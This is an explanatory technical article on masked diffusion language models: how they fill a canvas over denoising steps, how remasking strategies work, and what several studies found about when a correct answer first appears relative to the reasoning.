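# Early answer convergence in masked diffusion language models

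## How does a masked diffusion model write a response?

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes, in an order that need not run from left to right. Most language models in use today instead write one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, from first to last. When a response gives some reasoning and then an answer, a left-to-right model reaches the answer only after writing the reasoning, but a masked diffusion model can fill in the answer while most of the reasoning before it is still blank.

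Early answer convergence is the finding that a model's final answer is often identifiable well before the last pass. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it under that name. In one setting, the right answer was already the model's top choice by the halfway point in 97% of the grade-school problems it went on to get right. If that holds up, a decoder could stop early and save computation. It also raises doubt about whether the printed reasoning produced the answer. Both points depend on how these models generate text and when an answer counts as settled.

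### Two ways to generate text

A left-to-right model, also known as an autoregressive model, treats the probability of a text as a chain of next-token predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

Here L is the number of tokens and x^i is the i-th token. Each prediction can use only the tokens to its left. The model therefore writes tokens in the order they appear on the page, and its input includes the whole rationale (the reasoning text that the reader sees) when it picks an answer.

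Masked diffusion drops the chain. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built LLaDA, the model that most of the later experiments use. Their training procedure takes a text, draws a masking ratio t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. The network reads the damaged text in both directions and predicts the original token at every masked position. Training lowers this loss:

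$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

The original text is x_0, the damaged text is x_t, and M is the mask. The indicator restricts the sum to masked positions, and the factor 1/t compensates for lightly masked texts having few positions to score. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which left-to-right training lowers directly.

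Since t can be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the network trains on every pattern of gaps. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a text of length L, a masked diffusion model learns exponentially many prediction problems, compared with L for a left-to-right model. It also shows that some of these problems are far harder than next-token prediction, and that a trained model does much worse on some than on others. One of the problems is to predict the answer to a question before any of the reasoning has been filled in. Instruction fine-tuning covers this case directly, because it masks the response but not the question. So the model always outputs a prediction for the answer, even on the first pass, though it may be a bad one.

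### One denoising step

The model takes as input a question followed by a canvas, a fixed-length row of output positions that all start masked. The user picks the length, often 256 or 512 positions. If the response is shorter, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens, which the software then removes.

Generation then repeats one operation, the denoising step. The network takes the question and the whole canvas and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position at once. The most probable token at each masked position is its provisional prediction. A rule then picks a few of these positions, and the decoder writes their provisional predictions onto the canvas. In the standard sampler, these tokens are committed, meaning they are never masked again. The decoder discards the other predictions and leaves those positions masked.

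The number of positions to fill per step is a separate choice. With 512 positions and 256 steps, the model fills two per step, although the number can also depend on the model's predictions (*ReMaRL*, 2026). Filling many positions at once requires fewer passes but tends to reduce accuracy, because the model predicts the tokens in each step independently of one another. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school maths and on code rose as the number of steps approached the number of positions.

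*TeCoP* (2026) describes a loop in which the input to each pass contains only the committed tokens and the remaining masks, so the model's other predictions are discarded. According to *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), every mask enters the network as the same learned vector, so it holds no information about what the model predicted at that position one step earlier. If the provisional answer is "10" at step 40 and again at step 41, the network has computed the second "10" afresh from the question and the committed tokens.

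Some models and decoders depart from this standard loop. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) blends the top few predictions from the previous step into each remaining mask. Some fast decoders reuse hidden states from earlier steps, and others can mask a committed token again. The main experiments on early answers use the standard loop. Even there, a log of commitments records only which tokens became visible and when. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) points out that one cannot infer the order of computation inside the network from such a log.

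### Which positions the decoder fills

The rule that picks the positions is called the remasking strategy. The name comes from an equivalent description of the step, in which the network fills in every blank and the decoder then masks most of those predictions again. With "low-confidence remasking", the decoder masks the least confident predictions and keeps the *most* confident ones.

Random remasking picks positions at random, regardless of the predictions. This follows the theory, in which a position masked at noise level t stays masked at the next, lower level s with probability s/t. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) observes that the entire order could therefore be chosen before decoding begins. An answer at the end of the canvas is as likely to be unmasked early as any other token.

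Low-confidence remasking fills the masked positions whose top token has the highest probability, so the model writes easy tokens first, wherever they appear in the response.

Top-k-margin remasking, which Kim and colleagues proposed, instead fills the positions with the largest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46 at one position and 0.44 and 0.10 at another, low-confidence remasking fills the first, where the model is almost evenly split, and the margin rule fills the second. On Sudoku, where two digits often compete for a cell, a small masked diffusion model solved 6.88% of puzzles with random order, 18.51% with low-confidence remasking and 89.49% with the margin rule. On Zebra logic puzzles, however, low-confidence remasking and the margin rule both scored about 98%, and on grade-school maths Li and colleagues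 measured 63.8% for random order, 71.3% for low-confidence remasking and 72.4% for the margin rule.

Many decoders add a restriction to these rules. Semi-autoregressive decoding divides the canvas into blocks and completes them from left to right, filling the positions inside each block in any order. LLaDA first used blocks to fix a problem caused by its fine-tuning data, which padded short responses with end-of-text tokens. The instruction-tuned model therefore predicts those tokens too readily, and low-confidence remasking without blocks keeps so many of them that too little room is left for the response. Nie and colleagues found that this model scored 12.9% on grade-school maths with low-confidence remasking alone, 72.0% with random remasking, and 73.8% with low-confidence remasking inside blocks of 32. The base model, which had no such padding in its training, scored about 64% with or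 without blocks. Yeom and colleagues instead suppress the confidence of end-of-text tokens, without dividing the canvas.

Blocks strongly affect when an answer can appear. On a 256-position canvas with blocks of 32 and one position per step, the decoder cannot commit an answer in the last block until seven-eighths of the steps are over. The network still sees the whole canvas, so it makes a provisional prediction for the answer from the first step. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model, iLLaDA, that appends a fresh block of masks only after finishing the previous one. In that design, an answer in the last block has no position to inspect until that block is added.

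### The models and the test problems

Most of the evidence on early answers comes from a few open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. LLaDA-1.5 is the same model trained further on 350,000 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a less preferred response. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLaDA 1.5* that this extra training raised the model's score on grade-school maths by 4.7 points.

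Dream-7B began as an ordinary left-to-right model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and adapted them to masked diffusion with 580 billion tokens of further training. They kept Qwen's method of using the network's internal state at one position to predict the token at the next. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, suspect that this origin is why Dream behaved more like a left-to-right model in their tests than LLaDA did. A result on LLaDA alone may therefore be weak evidence about Dream.

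iLLaDA returns to training from scratch, with 12 trillion tokens. The LLaDA family also has much larger members, which Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled to 100 billion parameters.

Two recurring benchmarks are GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that each have a short number as the answer, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems whose answers can be expressions as well as numbers. In the iLLaDA paper's comparison of instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, LLaDA-8B scores 77.5%, Dream-7B 81.0%, iLLaDA 89.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 91.6%. On MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, the same four score 42.2%, 39.2%, 56.7% and 75.5%. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B get more than half of these harder problems wrong, so an answer that settles early on one of them may well be wrong.

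### A small worked example

For example, suppose a model has a canvas of eleven positions to answer the question "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2. How many pens are left?" The user has already written "Answer:" into the tenth position. The eleventh is the answer region, which holds the final answer. The decoder fills the ten remaining blanks, two per step, by low-confidence remasking. The probabilities in this example are invented.

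| Step | Canvas going in | Provisional answer | Tokens committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ Answer: □ | 10 (0.34) | "3" and "×" |
| 2 | 3 × □ □ □ □ □ □ □ Answer: □ | 12 (0.41) | "4" and "−" |
| 3 | 3 × 4 □ □ □ □ − □ Answer: □ | 10 (0.62) | "=" and the first "12" |
| 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 □ □ − □ Answer: □ | 10 (0.93) | the comma and the second "12" |
| 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 − □ Answer: □ | 10 (0.98) | "2" and the answer "10" |

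When every position in the response is still masked, the right answer, 10, is narrowly the most probable. Once a multiplication sign is visible, the product 12 becomes more probable. After the minus sign appears, 10 overtakes 12 again, and its probability rises as the model fills in the sum. At step 4, 10 already has a probability of 0.93, but the model does not unmask it yet because two other positions rank higher.

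A different remasking strategy could have produced a different answer. If the decoder had filled the answer position in step 2, it would have fixed "12", and the model would have predicted every later token with that wrong answer in context. If the decoder had filled the position in step 1, together with one token of the rationale, it would have fixed "10" before the other eight rationale tokens. That would be an answer-first trajectory, a run that commits the answer before the median token of the rationale that precedes it in the text. The backfill is the share of the rationale committed after the answer, here eight ninths.

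Li and colleagues show a similar case from a real run of LLaDA on a GSM8K problem about bolts of fibre. About halfway through decoding, the answer, 3, is in place, but the intermediate step 2 / 2 = 1 is still masked.

### Four meanings of "settled early"

Depending on what one means, the answer in the table settled at step 1, 3, 4 or 5.

The correct token first ranks highest at step 1. Li and colleagues use the step at which this happens for their headline figures, and only for runs whose final output contains the right answer. This measure requires an answer key, so a decoder cannot use it in practice. It is also generous, because it counts a guess that had a probability of 0.34 and lost its lead one step later.

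The top token stops changing at step 3, but this is clear only after the run has finished, because at step 3 the token could still have changed again. Li and colleagues recorded the last change for answers that turned out wrong and found that it mostly fell in the final fifth of the run. However, commitment freezes a token, so a rule that fills the answer position early also makes the answer stop changing early, however low the token's probability was at the time.

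The answer's confidence passes a threshold of 0.9 at step 4. This test suits an early exit, in which the decoder stops before its last planned step, because it requires neither an answer key nor knowledge of later steps. Li and colleagues measure confidence as the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, over the answer region and stops when the total is low enough, though a wrong token can pass either test.

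The decoder commits the answer at step 5. If an answer has several tokens, the step depends on the definition. Yeom and colleagues use the median of the tokens' commitment steps, while Yu and colleagues use the first step at which all the tokens are visible.

When the final answer is correct, the first match comes no later than the last change, and the last change comes no later than commitment. Passing the threshold has no fixed place in this order, because a token can pass it and later lose its lead, or the decoder can commit a token that never came close to it. The measures can also be many steps apart. If the canvas is divided into blocks, the right answer may rank highest from the first few steps, but the decoder may not commit it until the last block. One study could therefore report a very early answer and another a very late one for the same run.

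## How early does the correct answer appear during decoding?

The correct answer sometimes ranks first on the first pass and sometimes only near the end of decoding. The best-known figures come from Li and colleagues, who first published them in August 2025. They measured the first match, the earliest step at which the model's top-ranked tokens equal the true answer.

### First matches on GSM8K and MMLU

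Li and colleagues ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K and tracked the top-ranked token for each position at every decoding step. They recorded the first step at which these tokens matched the correct answer, as a percentage of all steps in the run, and counted only runs whose final output contained that answer. The canvas had 256 positions. One condition used low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32, and the other used random remasking without blocks. In some runs, they also placed the suffix "Answer:" on the canvas before decoding.

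| Remasking | Block length | Suffix | Match by 25% of steps | Match by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence | 32 | none | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence | 32 | "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 256 | none | 88.5% | 97.2% |

With random remasking, the suffix raised the share at a quarter of the steps from 88.5% to 94.6%.

The headline 97% figure is for random remasking, which was the less accurate of the two remasking rules in the paper's tests. With low-confidence remasking and no suffix, the correct answer had appeared by the halfway point of decoding in fewer than a quarter of the runs.

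The paper also covers MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, using an undivided canvas of 128 positions. In the best condition, the share with a match by the halfway point of decoding reached 99%.

Summaries of the work tend to omit these conditions. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), where two of the authors work, writes that the models converge on the correct answer well before the final step "in most cases", and that half the steps are enough to answer as many as 97–99% of problems correctly. The abstract of the conference version, *Diffusion Language Model Knows the Answer Before It Decodes* (Li, Zhou and colleagues), gives the percentages in nearly the same words. But a token that ranks first can later lose its lead, so a first match does not show that a decoder would have printed the right answer if it had stopped halfway. Testing that requires cutting runs short.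 Li, Zhou and colleagues did this separately when they evaluated their early-exit decoder, Prophet.

The percentages also cover only the problems the model solved. LLaDA-8B solved 77.1% of GSM8K with low-confidence remasking on a canvas of this size, so 24.2% of the solved problems is about 19% of all problems. Nie and colleagues measured 72.0% for random remasking on GSM8K, and 97.2% of that would be about 70% of all problems. A decoder cannot identify which problems are in the other 30%.

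### What the suffix changes

Some of the 24.2% may be short responses whose reasoning and answer were both finished by the halfway point. With blocks of 32 and one position per step, the decoder has filled the first 128 positions by then. LLaDA's full response to the problem about bolts of fibre has about 110 words, numbers and punctuation marks, so it would be complete by halfway, and the remaining steps would only write end-of-text tokens.

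The runs with the suffix are more informative. Li and colleagues put the suffix near the end of the canvas, followed by a few masks for the answer. A quarter of the way through a run, the decoder has filled only the first 64 positions and the masks after the suffix are untouched, yet the right answer had already ranked first there in 59.7% of the runs that ended correctly. Short responses cannot explain many of these matches. A finished correct answer always counts as a match, so without the suffix at most 7.9% of the correct runs can have finished by then. Unless the suffix made the responses much shorter, most of the matches came before the model had written its whole rationale.

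Li and colleagues suggest that the one-word suffix makes such a difference because, without a cue, the model spends the early steps working out the format of its output. A masked diffusion model predicts a token for each specific position, and the position of the answer depends on the length of the rationale. The model could strongly favour "3" as the answer and still not rank "3" first at any position, because the answer might belong at position 105, 109 or 120. The suffix removes that uncertainty. If so, the low figures without the suffix partly reflect how late the model settles the position of the answer, rather than the answer itself.

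The suffix marks where the answer goes without revealing any of its content, but it still changes the task. The 75.8% figure is for a model with a labelled slot to fill, which not every use of a language model provides. Li and colleagues restrict their early-exit method to tasks with an identifiable answer region, and warn that in open-ended writing the model may not converge clearly until late in the run.

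They also plotted how the top-ranked token at each position changed during two runs on one GSM8K problem, both with low-confidence remasking. The correct answer became top-ranked at step 119 without the suffix and at step 88 with it. Most tokens of the rationale changed many times before the decoder committed them, while the answer tokens changed far less often and stabilised earlier.

The heatmap shows only one problem, and its answer may have settled early because GSM8K answers are numbers, which may settle early wherever they occur. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, masked 40% of the tokens in short passages of ordinary text and had the base version of LLaDA-8B restore them in 32 steps. For each token, Lu recorded the step after which the prediction never changed. Numbers settled first, at 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns at 4.1,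 verbs at 4.5, function words such as "the" and "of" at 4.9, and punctuation at 5.0. Filling gaps in a mostly visible text is much easier than writing a solution from nothing, so the result may not carry over. Still, it would be fairer to compare the answer in the heatmap with the other numbers in the rationale than with all of its words.

### Why the random-order figures are so high

In the table, answers converge earlier with random remasking, but the two conditions also differ in block length, so the table does not show how much of the gap between 24.2% and 97.2% comes from the remasking rule.

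Two more conditions would separate the effects: random remasking in blocks of 32, and low-confidence remasking with the whole sequence as one block. The second would probably leave few correct runs to measure. Li and colleagues separately found that LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K with low-confidence remasking fell from 71.3% with blocks of 32 to 33.1% with blocks of 128. Random remasking in blocks would not have this problem. On MMLU, both remasking methods used a single block of 128, which removes the confound, but multiple-choice questions have a different problem, discussed below.

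Block length matters because it controls which tokens the model can condition on when it predicts the answer. After a quarter of the steps, the decoder has filled 64 positions in either condition. With blocks, these are the first 64 positions of the response, which often just restate the problem. With random order and no blocks, they are scattered over the whole response, so the model can also use parts of the later calculations and the concluding sentence to predict the answer.

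With random order, the decoder can also commit the answer itself early, which is a problem because the percentage excludes failed runs. If the answer is a single token and the canvas is undivided, the decoder has an even chance of committing it in the first half of the run. When that token is right, the run will probably end correct and count as an early match. When it is wrong, the run will probably keep it, end wrong and be excluded, in which case it can't lower the percentage.

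Repeated answers make this worse. In the fibre response, the final value 3 appears in the last sum, in the sentence that follows and after "The answer is". If the decoder fills positions at random, the chance that at least one of these three copies is visible is about 58% after a quarter of the steps and about 88% after half. Once one copy is visible, predicting the others is close to copying. An early guess at any of the three positions can therefore decide the answer, and most runs with a bad early guess are left out of the count.

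These points don't invalidate the 97.2% figure, but they do mean that it mixes early predictions with early commitments and would be high even for a model whose early predictions were only moderately good. The low-confidence figures with the suffix avoid most of this problem because the decoder cannot commit an answer in the last block until the end.

### A first match can be luck

Even a guesser with no information will hit the right answer if it gets enough tries. Take a model that picks one of four options at random, and does so independently on each of eight passes. The chance that it is right at least once is

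$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^8 \approx 0.90$$

By this measure, the guesser would have "found" the answer to 90% of the questions within eight steps. If an MMLU run takes one step per position, it has 64 steps before the halfway point.

Real predictions are not independent. Each pass adds only a token or two to the canvas and usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so 64 passes amount to far fewer than 64 separate guesses. But even perfectly correlated predictions would sometimes match by chance. A model that ranked "A" first on every question until it had written some reasoning would match from step 1 whenever the answer was A, which is about a quarter of the time. The true baseline for MMLU lies between the rates for independent and perfectly correlated predictions. One could estimate it by counting how often a particular *wrong* option also ranked first before halfway. If that happened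 in, say, 60% of runs, then 99% for the right option would be much less impressive.

The model is less likely to hit the correct answer by chance on GSM8K, where the answer could be any number. But the plausible candidates are often only the few quantities that appear in the problem or follow from it in one step.

A stricter measure would require the prediction to last, but this helps only to a limited extent because predictions that never change can also be wrong. In one of the runs Lu analysed, roughly six in ten of the tokens that were stable from the first pass were correct, compared with about three in ten of those that settled at steps 5 to 9 and just under half of those that settled later. Tokens that settled immediately were the most reliable group, but about four in ten of them were still wrong, and accuracy did not fall steadily with later settling.

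A decoder without access to the correct answer has to rely on confidence, which only weakly separated correct tokens from wrong ones in the same experiment. At the end of the run, the average top probability was 0.88 for tokens that turned out correct and 0.82 for those that turned out wrong.

### Correct answers that disappear

*Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2025) examines the failed runs that Li and colleagues excluded, and finds that many of them had contained the right answer at some point. In one 64-step run on a maths problem, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55, but by step 64 its answer was 2. Wang and colleagues call this temporal oscillation.

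To measure it, they read off an answer at every step. Filling every blank with its provisional prediction gives a complete draft of the response, and software can extract the answer from that draft. Let e(i, k) be 1 if the draft at step k answers question i correctly, and 0 otherwise. The ever-pass rate up to step t is then

$$\text{EverPass}(t) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\max_{k \le t} e(i,k)\right]$$

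The ever-pass rate is the share of all questions for which at least one draft so far has been right. The final pass rate counts only the last draft, as ordinary accuracy does. Wang and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K, MATH-500, SVAMP (simpler word problems) and Countdown (a game of combining given numbers to reach a target), using low-confidence remasking in blocks. The table shows their results for LLaDA-8B at three canvas lengths, as final rate / ever-pass rate in per cent.

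| Benchmark | 128 positions | 256 positions | 512 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5 / 80.5 | 76.3 / 85.2 | 78.2 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 27.4 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 45.6 | 35.8 / 47.2 |
| SVAMP | 84.0 / 91.3 | 83.3 / 89.3 | 84.7 / 86.7 |
| Countdown | 20.3 / 28.1 | 21.5 / 27.7 | 16.4 / 21.1 |

On GSM8K with 128 positions, the gap is 12 points. Since the model failed on 31.5% of the problems, the correct answer had appeared during decoding in more than a third of its failures. The gap shrinks to about 2 points with 512 positions, so a lack of space at shorter lengths may be part of the cause. On MATH-500, the gap stays above 11 points at every length, and the final answer was wrong for about a quarter to a third of the problems where a correct one had appeared. LLaDA-1.5 showed similar gaps.

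The answer that disappears is a provisional prediction, since committed tokens stay fixed. This can happen when the decoder commits to a mistake in the rationale and the predicted answer then shifts to fit it. A similar but harmless shift occurred in the pens example, when a visible multiplication sign briefly changed the predicted answer from 10 to 12.

The ever-pass rate has some of the same weaknesses as the first match. It requires the answer key, it can never fall below the final rate, and it can only grow as drafts are added. A correct draft may also be correct by luck, when the evidence available at that step favored a different answer. The gap between the ever-pass rate and the final rate is therefore an upper limit on what a perfect rule for picking among the drafts could gain.

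Because Wang and colleagues included the failures, their data also show more directly how accurate early answers are. On the first pass, with the whole canvas still masked, the draft answer was correct for about 39% of SVAMP problems but only about 4% of MATH-500 problems. Accuracy on SVAMP then fell noticeably between steps 3 and 20 before recovering. On Countdown, the drafts started out poor and improved steadily. Whether a correct answer is available early therefore depends heavily on the problem's difficulty, which the GSM8K figures alone would not show.

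### Voting across steps

If correct answers appear and then vanish, a decoder could look back over its drafts and choose the answer that came up most. Wang and colleagues tried this under the name temporal self-consistency voting. It costs almost nothing, because the network has already computed the drafts. With s for the fraction of the run completed, the rule picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s} f(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer at } s = a]$$

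They tested three weightings: equal votes (f = 1), votes that grow linearly (f = s) and votes that grow exponentially (f = e^{5s}).

Weighting the votes equally often lowered accuracy. LLaDA-8B fell from 76.3% to 73.4% on GSM8K with 256 positions, and from 16.4% to 11.3% on Countdown with 512 positions. Exponential weighting did best, with 78.7% on the same GSM8K test and an average gain of 1.5 points across all the benchmarks. The factor of 5 gave the largest gain of the values tested between 1 and 11, so a little of the 1.5 points may come from choosing the best-scoring value, although every value tested helped.

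The best-performing weights give the last nine drafts of a 64-step run more total weight than the first 55, so an answer that held from the start through step 55 would narrowly lose to one that replaced it at step 56 and stayed. The method therefore mostly corrects errors introduced in the last few steps. It recovers only 1.6 points of the 12-point gap on GSM8K with 128 positions, but 4.7 of 7.8 on Countdown. Counting all drafts equally should not have hurt accuracy if early drafts were as reliable as one would infer from the 97% headline figure.

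Voting also depends on having enough correct drafts. On Sudoku, where on average fewer than 5% of the drafts were correct, voting lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaDA from 5.5% to 2.8% with 512 positions.

Wang and colleagues then used the stability of the answer as a signal. They grouped the drafts of a run by the meaning of their answers and computed the entropy over the groups, which is zero if the answer never changes. Runs that ended correctly had lower entropy on average, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that wrong answers tend to keep changing until the last fifth of the run. Unlike the ever-pass rate, this entropy can be computed without an answer key, but only for a run that starts from masks. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that a model revising a finished program produces no such sequence of drafts, so neither early convergence nor oscillation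 can serve as a guide there.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B further with a reward for low entropy, without supplying correct answers. This raised its accuracy by 24.7 points on average on Countdown, but by at most 2 points on GSM8K. They computed the reward only from drafts in the second half of each decoding run because they considered the answers in the first half too rough to rely on. Even after this training, the ever-pass rate (the share of problems for which a correct answer appears at any step) remained higher than the share answered correctly at the final step.

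## What decides whether the answer or the reasoning is fixed first?

The network conditions on whichever the decoder commits first, the answer or the reasoning, when it predicts the other. Two papers from 2026 measured this order, and their results seem to conflict. In January, Yu and colleagues reported that LLaDA delays committing hard answers, even when it is prompted to print the answer before the reasoning. In August, Yeom and colleagues reported that on competition maths the same model usually commits the answer before most of the reasoning, even though it prints the answer last.

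Both groups ran LLaDA-8B with low-confidence remasking on an undivided canvas, unmasking one position per step. Their results conflict less than they seem to because each paper compares the answer with something different.

### Hard answers wait longer

Yu and colleagues wanted to test whether a model stays accurate when the prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. They call this order robustness. A left-to-right model given such a prompt has to choose its answer before writing any reasoning, but a masked diffusion model can leave the answer blank, fill in the reasoning to its right, and then go back to fill in the answer.

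On GSM8K or MATH-500, a wrong answer could come from misreading the question, bad arithmetic or the unusual layout. Yu and colleagues therefore built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems that separates finding the numbers from calculating with them. Each problem gives a formula for combining secret keys, whose values are scattered through about 1,000 tokens of filler text in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The formulas have four difficulty levels, D1 to D4. The answer-first prompt asks for the answer, then the reasoning, then a list of the keys.

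The canvas had 256 positions. For each run, Yu and colleagues recorded the exposure step, the first step at which every token of the answer is visible. The table gives the average exposure step under two remasking rules, and the accuracy with low-confidence remasking.

| Level | Formula | Exposure, forced left-to-right | Exposure, low-confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 | 99% |
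| D2 | X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 | about 55% |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 | about 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 | about 1% |

Low-confidence remasking causes the delay because it fills the positions with the most confident predictions first. Averaged over a whole run, the answer tokens had a probability of about 0.99 at D1 and about 0.55 at D4. A D4 answer therefore stays masked while higher-probability tokens fill the other positions. The decoder has no rule that puts reasoning before answers, and it does not distinguish answer tokens from other tokens.

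The left-to-right column is a control that uses the same network but makes the decoder always fill the leftmost mask. Exposure then rises by only 3.4 steps from D1 to D4, probably because harder formulas give longer numbers. The rest of the delay in the other column comes from letting the decoder choose positions by confidence.

However, the 203.1 average at D4 comes almost entirely from wrong answers, because LLaDA solved only 1 of the 109 problems. That one correct answer appeared notably earlier than the wrong ones. The pattern is similar but milder at D3, where correct answers appeared at about step 30 on average, against 63.1 for all answers. The longest waits were mostly on problems where the model never became confident, so they are poor evidence that it worked through the reasoning before answering.

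Two features of the measure may inflate the figure further. First, exposure depends on the last answer token, so one late digit delays it for the whole answer. A D4 answer can have six digits and a minus sign, while a D1 answer never exceeds 60. Second, the count includes steps spent on end-of-text tokens. LLaDA did better on these problems with a canvas of only 64 positions, so a good part of the 256 positions may be padding.

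### Waiting explains only part of the robustness

On ReasonOrderQA, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 69.0% with the reasoning first to 57.3% with the answer first. Qwen2.5-7B, the left-to-right model that Dream was adapted from, fell from 91.8% to 29.4%. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored about 55% in either order, while Qwen scored about 23% with the answer first. Yu and colleagues credit the confidence mechanism, which they say delays hard answers until the reasoning is in place.

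Their own comparison of remasking rules weakens that explanation. Random remasking ignores confidence, so it cannot delay hard answers in particular. With random remasking, LLaDA still lost 15% of its accuracy when the layout was reversed, compared with 17% under low-confidence remasking. Even when decoding was forced to go left to right, which fixed the answer within the first dozen or so steps, LLaDA lost 26%, compared with 68% for Qwen. Something else must explain most of the difference between the two models. One possible explanation is that Qwen benefits far more from writing its reasoning first, so it loses more accuracy when the answer comes first.

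Choosing the decoding order by confidence does improve absolute scores. With the answer first, LLaDA scored 47.2% in left-to-right order, 51.1% in random order, 57.3% with low-confidence remasking and 60.0% with the top-k-margin rule.

Yu and colleagues also describe two conditions under which the mechanism breaks down. One is that the answer and the other tokens are similar in difficulty. At D2, adding and subtracting three numbers is not much harder for the model than copying them out of the passage. The answer gets high confidence almost at once, and because the remasking rule uses only confidence, the decoder commits the answer at about step 13, although it is wrong in nearly half the runs. Accuracy hardly improves after step 20, since most answers can no longer change. At D3, where the multiplication is clearly harder than the copying, the accuracy of the predicted answer rises from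 about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end. Early commitment does no harm at D1 because nearly all the answers are right.

The other condition is a long canvas. Yu and colleagues tracked when the provisional predictions listed the secret keys almost perfectly. Depending on the level, this took 4 to 11 steps with 64 positions and 20 to 87 with 256. With 256 positions, the model's answers also improved less after that point. Part of the increase in steps occurs because each step fills a smaller share of a longer canvas. As a percentage of canvas length, the delay doubles from 17% to 34% at D1 but shrinks from 14% to 8% at D4.

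### Easy to delay, and still ahead of the reasoning

An exposure step gives the time of the answer only. To find out whether the answer came before the reasoning, one also needs the time of the reasoning, and Yeom and colleagues measured both. Let c(i) be the step at which position i commits, divided by the total number of steps. Let t_A be the median of c(i) over the answer tokens and t_R the median over the rationale positions printed before the answer. The order gap is

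$$g = t_A - t_R$$

and a run is answer-first when g is negative. Ties aside, that means a backfill (the share of the rationale committed after the answer) above about 50%.

On MATH-500 with 512 positions, LLaDA-8B committed the answer 22.9% of the way through the run (roughly step 117) and the median rationale token 50.1% of the way through (roughly step 257). Of the runs, 73.9% were answer-first, and in the typical run the model wrote 77% of the rationale after the answer.

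He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar pattern on GSM8K. Without blocks, LLaDA tends to commit both ends of the canvas early and the middle last. Confidence before the first commitment is also highest near the two ends, which they attribute to formatting. The model can predict how a solution opens and closes before it can predict the calculations in between. Once the closing phrase is on the canvas, the answer's position is known, and the answer token may then be committed early. Individual runs vary, though, and in one that the paper shows in full, the order is broadly left to right, with some spans of arithmetic left blank until late.

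The two papers' results on MATH-500 are closer than their headline claims suggest. With the answer printed first, Yu and colleagues found that it was exposed at about step 49 for the two easiest levels and between steps 68 and 73 for the other three. On a canvas of 256 positions, that is 19% to 29% of the run. The 22.9% that Yeom and colleagues measured falls inside this range, though the match is only rough because the canvases, layouts and definitions differ. The papers describe the timing differently because they use different baselines. Yu and colleagues call the answer delayed because a left-to-right decoder would expose it at step 12 or 13, while Yeom and colleagues call it early because the median rationale token takes until halfway through the run to commit.

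Yeom and colleagues found that harder problems are more often answer-first. The share rises from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH to 92.2% at the hardest, and from 4.5% to 41.1% on GSM8K as the reference solution gets longer. Answers to harder GSM8K problems were committed slightly later (a correlation of 0.144 between difficulty and commitment time), but this link disappeared once they controlled for the timing of the rationale. On MATH-500 they found no significant link between difficulty and commitment time. Difficulty probably delays the rationale more than the answer, because a hard problem needs more intermediate steps, many of them uncertain, which move the median rationale token later while the answer stays roughly where it was.

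### Room on the canvas

On MATH-500, LLaDA's tendency to fix its answer before its reasoning depends heavily on canvas length. The table shows the typical backfill that Yeom and colleagues measured without blocks.

| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 84% | 2% |
| 512 | 77% | 80% | 2% |
| 768 | 46% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,024 | 2% | 6% | 1% |

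Many LLaDA runs on a short canvas commit an answer early and then keep generating text until the canvas is full. With a longer canvas, more runs generate the reasoning first, then commit the answer and stop. LLaDA-8B commits about 49 rationale tokens before the answer on the shortest canvas and about 317 on the longest.

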